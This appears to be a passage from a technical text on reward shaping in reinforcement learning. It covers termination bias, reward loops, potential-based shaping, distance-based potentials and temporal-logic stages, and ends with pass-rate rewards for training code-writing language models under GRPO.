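The same problem is well known in imitation learning, which trains agents to copy demonstrations. In a popular method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) examines two common versions of this reward. The first, −log(1 − D), is always positive, which gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode (*survival bias*). The second, log D, is always negative, which gives it a reason to end the episode quickly (*termination bias*). A shortfall penalty at every step is never positive, so it also has termination bias.

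Either bias can suit a task. In Cart Pole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, the agent earns 1 per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the top.

Jena and colleagues tested the two rewards on small grid worlds. Some tasks ended only when the agent reached the goal or ran out of time. In the simpler of these, agents with the always-negative reward learned to reach the goal even when the experimenters fixed D at 0.5. Every action then received the same penalty, so the reward contained no information about the expert, and the agents solved the task because of termination bias alone. Other tasks also ended if the agent opened the wrong door or touched lava, and the always-negative reward led to worse policies in those tasks. The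 results are averages over only three training runs.

Survival bias is easy to produce as well. Suppose an expert-like action earns R, any other action earns 0, and the agent is one step from finishing. Finishing earns R and ends the episode. The agent could instead alternate between a wrong move and a right one, earning

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

This is at least R for any γ of about 0.618 or more, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 50R.

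*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces two small environments for detecting these biases. Each has three states, and episodes last at most ten steps. The agent can alternate between the first two states or move from the second to the third, which ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep the episode going as long as possible, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

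Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm fifteen times. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. An implementation could therefore look much better than it is on a benchmark where its bias suits the task. Another method, which learns a reward by comparing recorded segments of behaviour, matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. It compared segments of equal length without accounting for early endings. Because every step in these environments gives the same reward, it could learn nothing from these comparisons.

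Leaving is the correct policy in EarlyTerm−, so an agent that stays there has failed to learn the task. When an agent leaves the corridor, the fault is in the reward, because the agent has learned what the reward favors and better training would only make it leave more reliably.

One proposed fix for imitation learning, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, learns a reward for the state the agent enters after an episode ends. Jena and colleagues object that this method doesn't distinguish between endings. In the corridor, too, adding the same fixed charge to the exit and the goal would leave the gap of 45 points unchanged. Jena and colleagues instead use the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like actions and negative for others. They report that it overcame both biases in their tests.

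### Loops

The designer might reward progress instead of penalizing distance. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step in the corridor and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward and nothing for a step back. The agent then gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so stepping forward and back earns it 1 point and returns it to where it started. Without a time limit or discounting, it can earn any number of points by going back and forth without reaching the goal.

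With a limit of 500 steps, the best policy is to go back and forth for 490 steps and then walk to the goal, completing the task as late as possible. This earns 245 + 20 + 100 = 365, whereas walking straight to the goal earns 120.

Discounting can remove the incentive to loop if γ is low enough. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and walking straight to the goal is worth about 110, so the agent walks to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the walk about 119, so the agent keeps looping and never reaches the goal.

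Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. A simulated racing boat that circled for points later became a better-known example.

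### Potential-based shaping

To remove the loop, the designer can charge as much for a step back as a step forward earns. Ng and colleagues put this idea in a general form. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and when the agent moves from s to s′ it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A natural potential for a shortfall d is Φ = −λd. With γ = 1, the agent earns λ for each unit it removes from the shortfall and loses λ for each unit it adds. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential-based shaping to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. A walker who climbs a hill and returns to the same spot has gained no height, whatever the route.

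To find what these extra rewards add to an episode's return, discount them and add them up:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The agent's actions cannot change Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. If the episode never ends, the potentials are bounded, and γ is below 1, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. The shaping then adds the same amount to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged.

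Ng and colleagues prove this using *Q-values*. Q*(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which R is the task's own reward:

Q*(s, a) = average of [R + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

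Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution, so the Q-values of the shaped task are the original ones minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action doesn't change. The same argument works for the value of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one.

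### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also show that the potential-based form is necessary if the designer knows nothing about the environment. If an added reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which it makes a suboptimal policy look best.

An added reward that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks, as the 3-point bonus in the corridor does at γ = 0.99. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task.

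*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment has added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged but lack the potential-based form. The researchers also found that a guarantee about the best policy helps little if the agent never learns that policy. They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, using a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Existing methods try to keep such a bonus from changing the best policy, for example by subtracting the total bonus collected on the last step of the episode or by fading the bonus to zero during training. None of the existing methods they tested beat the unmodified bonus. Their own method, which changes the bonus only when it would alter which action looks best, did beat it, but it relies on the agent's estimates of each action's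 value.

### How the episode has to end

The corridor is an episodic task, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero. The original proof assumes that an undiscounted task ends in a single absorbing state, which gives every ending the same potential. But the corridor's exit is ten steps short of the goal. If the exit keeps its potential of −10, the shaping rewards add up to 10 for an agent that walks to the goal and 0 for one that leaves.

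*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this leads to the wrong choice. An agent can end the episode in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

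His solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. A state where the time limit stops the agent has zero potential only on that occasion, and can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final shaping reward to zero instead of the final potential, but this doesn't work, because the states just before the end can still have different potentials.

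The table shows the total that each rule adds to the agent's return in the corridor, with λ = 1 and γ = 1.

| Rule | Walk to the goal | Leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty at the end | 0 | −10 |
| Penalty at every step | −55 | −10 |
| Potential-based, exit keeps its potential | +10 | 0 |
| Potential-based, final shaping reward set to zero | +9 | 0 |
| Potential-based, final potential set to zero | +10 | +10 |

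An agent trained only on the last rule would have no reason to choose the goal over the exit, so the designer still needs a task reward for reaching the goal.

The first and third rules differ only by a constant of 10. With Φ = −λd, the term left at the end of an episode is −γᴺλ times the final shortfall, which is an end-of-episode penalty. A designer who rewards progress and penalizes setbacks, but forgets to set the final potential to zero, is therefore applying that penalty step by step. This gives the agent earlier feedback, which may be useful, but the penalty still changes the objective, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

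The van carrying ten parts of one machine shows the effect. Its safe route always delivers nine parts, and its risky route delivers either ten or six with equal probability. If the only reward is 1 for a complete machine, the expected reward is 0.5 on the risky route and 0 on the safe one. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero keeps the risky route ahead. An end-of-day penalty of λ per missing part changes the expected totals to 0.5 − 2λ for the risky route and −λ for the safe one, so the van switches to the safe route when λ exceeds 0.5.

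Grześ shows that in undiscounted tasks that always end, the final potential doesn't have to be zero, as long as it is the same at every ending. With discounting, a non-zero final potential C adds γᴺC to the return, where N is the number of steps in the episode. The agent then has a reason to hurry if C is positive and to delay if it is negative.

A nonzero final potential can also change how several agents behave together. Grześ describes a two-agent game that ends after two moves, in which the worst outcome is worth −10. If that outcome has a high enough potential, going there becomes a new equilibrium, so neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

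### Payment for standing still

Discounting produces a strange result even when the designer does all of this correctly. Suppose γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and the agent is 50 units short of its target. If it stands still, its shaping reward is

0.99 × (−50) − (−50) = 0.5

An agent that does nothing receives a reward of (1 − γ)λd at every step, where d is the shortfall, so the reward is largest when the most work remains. With γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and a shortfall of 50 units, doing nothing earns 0.50, reducing the shortfall by one unit earns 1.49, and increasing it by one gives −0.49. But if the agent is more than 99 units short, even moving a unit further from the target earns a small positive reward.

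These rewards for progress don't change which policy is best, because their discounted total is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that stands still forever receives 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. An agent that finishes the task also receives 50, however it gets there, because the sum is −Φ(s₀) when the final potential is zero. The two agents' returns therefore differ only by the task's own reward.

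An agent at the start of training doesn't have these totals. Suppose it uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each Q-value and adjusts it after every action towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. If all the estimates start at zero and the agent stands still first, standing still then has a higher estimate than any action it hasn't tried. The agent repeats it, and each repetition moves the estimate closer to 50. When the agent eventually moves forward at random, the estimate for moving forward is adjusted only towards 1.49, because the estimates for the next state are still zero. Standing still can therefore keep the higher estimate for a long time.

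Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why the starting estimates matter so much. He compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that instead has Φ(s) added to its starting estimates. Given the same experience, both make the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values, as they do in the most common methods.

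Using Φ = −λd is therefore like starting with lower estimates where more work remains. If the task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, those estimates are far too pessimistic. Wiewiora notes that pessimistic estimates can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a corridor where each step gives a reward of −1, however, −d is the best achievable return from each position, so the estimates are right from the start. Ng and colleagues used a potential of this kind in a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the steps required, and the agent learned substantially faster.

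Leaving γ out of the formula, so that the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), avoids rewarding the agent for standing still but loses the guarantee. The simplified reward equals the potential-based one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is a small shortfall penalty at every step. Unless the designer corrects for it, this penalty brings back some of the termination bias.

### Shifting the potential

A designer can also base the potential on completed work instead of missing work. The two potentials differ by a constant and leave the same policies optimal, but they give the agent different incentives early in training. With the completed-work potential, an agent that has completed 50 units loses 0.5 per step by standing still, but it can also lose reward by making slow progress. Going from 80 completed units to 80.5 changes its reward by 0.99 × 80.5 − 80, or about −0.3.

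Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when changes are small enough, continuous potentials generally reward setbacks if they are negative and penalize improvements if they are positive. They recommend adding a constant, b / (γ − 1), to the potential of every state except those in which an episode ends. This changes the reward for every step except the last by b. Cancelling the reward of 0.5 for standing still would take b = −0.5, which means adding 50 to the potential.

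They choose b to match the agent's starting estimates and the task's usual reward per step:

b = (1 − γ) · starting estimate − usual reward

They also make the potential grow exponentially, so that the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is the same however far the agent has got. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.95, an improvement has to cover about 1.5% of the distance scale to earn one.

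They tested this on a grid world with a single goal, using Q-learning with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal paid a reward, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting estimate. The potential was a perfect guide to the goal in every run, so the failures came from the mismatch.

The shift worked less reliably when every step carried a penalty of 1. With starting estimates of zero, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers the potentials by 20 at γ = 0.95. The potential at the end of an episode still has to be zero, so any ending, even a timeout, brings an extra 20 points. In some runs the agent quickly found the goal, while in others it kept returning to places where earlier episodes had timed out. Reaching the goal was still the best policy, but the agents in those runs did not learn it within the training time.

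Positive potentials create the opposite problem at the goal, because setting the final potential to zero takes back the shaping reward the agent has received. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train a potential on a model's judgements about which of two images is closer to a stated goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and they cap the potential at 0.9, so the net reward for the last step is always at least 0.1. Without the cap, reaching the goal could look like a loss early in training. They can use a small, less accurate model because mistakes in the potential may slow learning but don't change which policies are best.

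The 2025 experiments also included Cart Pole and Mountain Car, with neural networks in place of a table of estimates. On Cart Pole, where the reward is 1 per step, agents learned faster than without shaping when b was zero or negative, and failed when it was positive. On Mountain Car, where the reward is -1 per step, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and did best with b = 1. The potential for Mountain Car was the car's speed, which is an imperfect measure of progress because the car has to slow down to change direction.

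## Measuring progress by distance or by completed stages

Distance to the goal was an exact measure of the remaining work in the corridor, but it is less reliable in many other tasks. A van parked 200 metres from an address but across a river may take longer to deliver a parcel than a van two kilometres away on the same side as the address. A penalty on distance helps only if reducing the distance brings the agent closer to finishing the task.

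### A goal behind a wall

Suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a goal six squares to the east. It can walk three squares east before it meets a wall, and the only opening in the wall is four squares north of there. When the episode ends, the agent loses 1 point for each square of straight-line distance from the goal.

Walking east to the wall lowers the penalty from 6 to 3. To get any closer, the agent first has to walk north to the opening, which takes it further from the goal.

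| Position | Steps taken from the wall | Straight-line distance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the wall | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Beside the opening | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| In the opening | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Beyond the wall, heading south | 8 | 2.2 | 3 |
| At the goal | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is still to reach the goal, where the penalty is zero. But the penalty doesn't drop below 3 until the agent has taken eight steps of the detour, and an agent moving at random would take a particular eight-step route only about once in 65,536 attempts. Short excursions from the wall score worse than staying there, so a method that improves the policy in small steps leaves the agent stuck at a *local optimum*, a policy that is better than all similar ones but worse than the best. As in the corridor, doubling the penalty rate doesn't help.

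The designer could instead penalize path length, the number of steps on the shortest open route. Each step of the detour reduces path length by 1, so the agent would gain from its first step north.

### Early experiments with distance rewards

In 1999, Ng and colleagues found faster learning in a grid world without walls, using a potential based on the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), this distance equals the path length when nothing is in the way. The result therefore supports using a good measure of progress, but it is weak evidence about how well straight-line distance would work in a maze.

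In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) describe another task without obstacles. The state is a row of n bits, and the agent flips one bit per step until the row matches a target. It loses 1 point for every step without a match. With 40 bits there are over a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent practically never finds the target and its attempts all score the same. A penalty equal to the number of wrong bits solves the problem, because the agent can correct each bit separately and never has to flip a correct bit to make progress.

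"Hindsight Experience Replay" keeps the success-or-failure reward. After a failed attempt, the algorithm stores a second copy of the attempt with the agent's final state as the target. The agent takes the target as an input, so it can learn from these relabelled successes how to reach other targets. A standard Q-learning network solved the bit-flipping task with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with hindsight replay.

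Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. Agents using hindsight replay did better with the success-or-failure reward than with shaped rewards. The researchers write that a shaped reward often compromises on the result the designer cares about.

That result depends on the training method. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared success-or-failure rewards with dense ones, which give graded feedback along the way. Agents with hindsight replay learned from both but did better with success-or-failure rewards. Without hindsight replay, agents usually learned more easily from dense rewards. The paper suggests that dense rewards did worse with replay because their totals are harder to predict and because they push the agent towards one strategy. For example, a penalty on an object's distance from its target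 discourages a robot from moving the object away to get a better grip.

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng et al., 2019) tested distance rewards in a maze with walls. The agent earned 1 if it reached the goal. Otherwise, it lost an amount equal to its final distance from the goal, which is a shortfall penalty at the end of the episode. It received only its own coordinates and the goal's. In five training runs with PPO, the agent never reached the goal and kept ending up in a corridor at the top of the maze. Hindsight replay with a success-or-failure reward succeeded in only one run of five, so avoiding the distance reward did not solve the exploration problem either.

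Their solution, called Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. Unless an attempt succeeds, its reward is

min(0, distance from the other attempt's endpoint − distance from the goal)

In the maze with the wall, two attempts that both end at the wall each score −3. If one ends there and the other ends beside the opening, the second scores −1, because it is five squares from the goal but four from its sibling. The attempt that ended closer to the goal scores 0, so the algorithm leaves it out of training unless it succeeded or the two ended close together. This stops the wall from attracting the agent. The method reached the goal in all five runs, and its reward reverts to the plain success reward once the agent succeeds reliably.

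### When the best policy is safe but learning fails

Potential-based shaping, which Trott and colleagues did not use, leaves the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether that guarantee is enough for agents to learn the task. They used two 9×9 grid worlds where a barrier with one opening separates the agent from the goal. The barrier is a wall in one world and lava in the other, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no task reward. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, with a small deduction for time.

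The agent had no memory, and its input covered only a 7×7 or 5×5 area of the grid. The experimenters used the full map to calculate two potentials, one from straight-line distance and one from path length. Both had a final value of zero at the goal and in lava, so neither changed how policies ranked, apart from a small effect at the time limit. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, with ten runs per entry.

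| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Path-length potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava world, agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. The path-length potential led them through it. With the larger view, 6% of final attempts under the path-length potential ran out of time without crossing the lava line, compared with 23% under the straight-line potential. The path-length potential's advantage over no shaping was borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). In the wall world, agents already did well without shaping, so there was little to gain.

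The straight-line potential also led agents into the lava more often. During the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, 53% of attempts ended in lava, compared with 29% under the path-length potential and 23% without shaping. Part of the reason is that the potential is set to zero when an attempt ends. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava raises the straight-line potential from −0.5 to 0, which earns the agent 0.5, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. The guarantee still holds, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet.

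The path-length potential caused a different problem in the wall world. With the smaller view, three of ten runs never learned the task, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time earned about 2.5 to 2.8 undiscounted points, and one that reached the goal earned about 2.1. This looks like the reward for standing still described earlier. But when the experimenters shifted the potential so that the agent lost points for standing still, two of ten runs still never learned. They suggest that the agent's value estimates may be too hard to learn from such a small view, but they did not test this.

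Another version of the reward gave a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance and no penalty for increasing it. The agents learned neither task in any of the 20 runs. They went in loops and collected about 11 points in bonuses per episode, far more than the reward for reaching the goal.

These numbers come from small grids and a single training method, so they may not carry over to larger tasks. The ranking of the two distances has some support from a 2026 experiment, cited by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, in which drones flying at 9 metres per second succeeded 0% of the time with straight-line distance and 43.75% with path length. That experiment rewarded progress without using the potential-based form, so its reward may also have changed which policy was best.

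### Estimating distance without a map

Calculating path length requires a map, and a designer with a good map may not need reinforcement learning to find the route. In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) propose estimating the number of actions to the goal from experience. They let an agent act at random, then train a neural network to predict the discounted reward from each state. Discounting makes the predictions higher where fewer actions remain. They use the prediction as a potential and fade it out during training. The method works only if random behaviour occasionally reaches the goal, since otherwise the network has no rewards to learn from.

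Many tasks have no obvious distance to estimate. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) scores progress by the similarity between a camera image and a written description of the finished task, such as an open drawer. On images taken at known stages of successful robot attempts, the score rose from one stage to the next in 72% of cases and missed real progress in the rest. Robots trained with the score as an extra reward still learned faster than those trained with hand-written rewards alone. But the reward includes a bonus at every step for appearing close to completion. This bonus isn't potential-based, so errors in the score could change which policy is best.

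### Counting stages

Some tasks have natural stages, which a designer can count instead of measuring distance. Ng and colleagues extended their grid world with four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because an agent standing next to the goal with no flags has nearly all its work left. They used the potential

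Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of stages completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps from start to goal. The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next stage. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. Without discounting, the agent earns 10 for each flag and 5 for reaching the goal, and nothing for the steps in between. It still has to find each flag by exploring, but it gets feedback after one flag instead of five stages. Agents learned faster with this potential than without shaping.

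An agent in this world can't put a flag back, but in other tasks an agent can undo a stage and repeat it to collect the reward again. If a designer wants a robot to carry a puck home and rewards it for each grasp, the robot can collect more reward by repeatedly grasping and dropping the puck, like the agent going back and forth in the corridor. A potential based on the current stage would penalize each drop. Another solution is to add a record of completed stages to the state and reward each stage only once. Used alone, this still lets the robot grasp the puck, drop it and keep the reward.

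### Tasks written in temporal logic

Counting completed stages is harder when a task allows several orders or forbids some events. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules about what must happen and when, such as "collect the orange and blue flags in either order, and never touch the yellow one before you finish". A program can translate such a rule into an *automaton*, a set of stages in which particular events trigger moves from one stage to another.

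Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2025), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule as an example. Its automaton has five stages: no flags, blue only, orange only, finished and failed. The algorithm gives each stage a distance from completion: 2 with no flags, 1 with either flag, 0 when finished and 15 when failed. The reward equals the reduction in distance, but the agent earns it only for transitions that the automaton can't reverse, so going round a cycle earns nothing.

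These distances depend only on the rule, not on where the flags are. In the example, episodes last at most 25 steps and γ is 0.9. The agent can collect a blue flag in 10 steps, but then has too little time to reach the orange one. It can also walk 16 steps to the orange flag and collect a different blue flag four steps later. The one-flag policy earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, while the two-flag policy earns 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34, so the best policy leaves the task half finished.

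Under stage credit, the agent stalls here because both stages give the same reward and it can get the first one sooner by giving up the second. With γ above about 0.915, collecting both flags would give a higher return. Even without discounting, an agent can stall if the effort of the next stage outweighs its reward, by the same stopping rule that made the van leave parcels behind.

Kwon and colleagues also tried penalizing every step without progress in proportion to the remaining distance. This created the same termination bias as in the corridor. The best of the three policies in the table was then to walk straight into the yellow flag, because that ended the penalties after five steps.

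| Policy | Progress reward | With step penalty | Progress reward after update | With step penalty after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| Both flags | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 | 12.97 |
| Yellow flag | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |

The last two columns show the solution. After a set number of episodes, the algorithm checks how often the agent finishes the task. If the success rate is too low, the algorithm finds the furthest stage the current policy reaches and raises the reward for getting past it. In the example, the second flag's reward rises from 1 to 101, so collecting both flags becomes the best policy. The algorithm also shrinks the weight of the step penalty at each update, because the increased distances would otherwise make that penalty very large.

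Kwon and colleagues prove that, if the increase is large enough, a finite number of updates produces a reward with an optimal policy that reaches the furthest achievable stage. But their definition counts a stage as reached even if the policy gets there only rarely. Suppose an agent can collect one flag for certain, or take a route that yields both flags 1% of the time and none otherwise. Without discounting, the certain flag earns 1 and the gamble initially averages 0.02. After the update raises the total reward for both flags from 2 to 102, the gamble averages 1.02, so the agent gives up the certain flag, which is a bad trade if each flag has value of its own.

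### Tasks that may be impossible to finish

Stage credit is the right objective when completed parts are valuable in themselves, as with the grocery deliveries. It also helps when the agent may be unable to finish. If an agent must collect mail and deliver it to an office that is locked, every policy scores zero under an all-or-nothing reward. Potential-based shaping leaves the policies tied, so collecting the mail ranks no higher than crashing into an obstacle.

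Kwon and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, including fetching coffee and mail for an office and driving a taxi. Each task had a deterministic version, a version with random errors in the agent's movements, and a version in which some stages were impossible. They ran each method ten times. The comparison methods also tracked progress through an automaton but used potential-based shaping. When some stages were impossible, those methods failed to learn effectively, while agents trained with the adaptive rewards completed more of the task.

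The tests gave a point for every completed stage, which favoured the adaptive rewards because the comparison methods did not reward completed stages. When Kwon and colleagues separately added a point per stage to the comparison methods' rewards, performance got worse. They suggest that the potential-based shaping may have rewarded agents for entering failed states, as it did with the lava. But that experiment covered only deterministic versions of the office and taxi tasks, so it doesn't show how stage credit would affect those methods when completion is impossible.

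The reward for each stage should depend on how hard the stage is to reach. A simple reward of 1 per stage usually did worst, but it did as well as the adaptive rewards on a running-robot task whose stages were equally far apart. The adaptive rewards did worse than two of the comparison methods in the office environment with random movement errors. Kwon and colleagues think the agent learned to fetch coffee from the nearer of two places, which left it with a longer route to the mail and the office.

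### Partial credit within a stage

An automaton's stages are all-or-nothing, so the agent gets no feedback between stages. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each condition a value between 0 and 1 instead of treating it as true or false. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 when it tilts about 12 degrees. If two conditions must both hold, their combined value is the lower of the two. A condition that must always hold gets its lowest value in the episode, and one that must eventually hold gets its highest.

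At every step, the program that calculates the reward, called a monitor, gives the agent the rule's current value. If the rule is "eventually reach the target", a cart that gets halfway and then rolls back keeps receiving the reward for getting halfway. The paper's example uses a stricter rule, that the cart must reach the target and stay there. In a finite episode, the value of that rule equals the cart's latest progress, so rolling back lowers the reward. This also solves the problem of the robot that grasps a puck and drops it, provided that the designer's rule requires the robot to keep holding the puck.

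Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors on twelve standard tasks, measuring how much of each task the agent completed, averaged over training. Agents trained with the graded monitor scored higher on eleven tasks. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part arm, they scored 94.8% against 4.8%, and on a pendulum task 72.1% against 45.0%. The difference was slight on most of the small grid worlds.

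The completion measure was also graded, at least in the cart example, where it averaged the values for balance and position. It therefore partly measured what the graded monitor rewarded, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the agent finished the task more often. The tasks' original hand-written rewards also beat the graded monitor on nine of the twelve tasks, although some used information the monitors didn't have.

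The exception among the twelve was Frozen Lake, a small grid world where the agent crosses ice with holes in it. The yes-or-no monitor scored 62.2% there and the graded one 59.0%. Adalat and Belardinelli often preferred yes-or-no conditions for small grid worlds, because a distance that ignores obstacles can keep the agent exploring the wrong area.

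## Paying for the share of tests a program passes

Programmers check a program by running it on tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the output with the correct one. Such tests can also score the programs a language model writes during training. If a program passes k of its n tests, the *pass-rate reward* is k/n, which is ordinary partial credit with the n tests as the target. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 only if the program passes every test.

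Tests are as easy to count as parcels, but they measure the remaining work less reliably. A program that passes 84% of its tests may need one corrected line, or it may use a method that can never pass the rest. In the second case, the pass rate understates the remaining work, just as straight-line distance understates the length of the path to a goal behind a wall.

### How GRPO compares attempts

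GRPO, the group-based training method from the first section, compares each program's reward r with μ, the average for its group. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation σ, which gives the program's *advantage*:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Implementations add a tiny constant to σ so that they never divide by zero.

Suppose a model writes four programs that pass 0.84, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 of the tests. The mean is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the advantages are 1.71, −0.44, −0.44 and −0.83. Training reinforces only the first program, even if its approach can't lead to a correct program and one of the others needs only a small fix. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all four programs score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

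Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. The task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One program relied on dividing very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to a correct solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The pass-rate reward made the slow program more likely and the one closer to correct less likely.

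Using the pass rate as the reward can also change which policy is best, as partial credit did with the van's safe and risky routes. It favours a brute-force program that always passes 84% of the tests over a better algorithm that passes all of them half the time and 20% otherwise. Potential-based shaping can't correct this if the episode ends after one program, because it adds the same amount to every program's reward.

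When the pass rate is the only reward, GRPO also cancels the penalty rate. If the designer deducts λ times the share of failed tests, a larger λ multiplies both r − μ and σ by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. Raising λ made the delivery van finish more of its work, but here it has no effect unless the reward contains another term, such as a deduction for length. For the same reason, the advantages are the same whether the reward is the share of tests passed or the number passed. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the number passed as the reward for programs.

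Dividing by σ makes small differences count as much as large ones. If three programs pass 50 of 100 tests and a fourth passes 51, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, slightly more than the program that passed 84% in the earlier group. A related method, reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other programs without dividing by σ. It gives the program that passed 51 tests an advantage of 0.01 and the one that passed 84% an advantage of 0.57.

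Some designs give partial credit to programs that pass no tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output, with up to 0.4 more for passing tests. A program that prints nonsense scores 0.6, while a nearly correct one that crashes scores 0.2. Once every program in a group prints something, the shared 0.6 cancels out and only differences in pass rate remain.

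### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues trained three language models with each reward and kept the other settings the same. They trained on 3,521 competition-style Python problems from two collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and tested on 403 others. Each run lasted 768 updates, and each update used 16 new programs for each of 64 problems. The table shows the results as percentages, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs passes every test.

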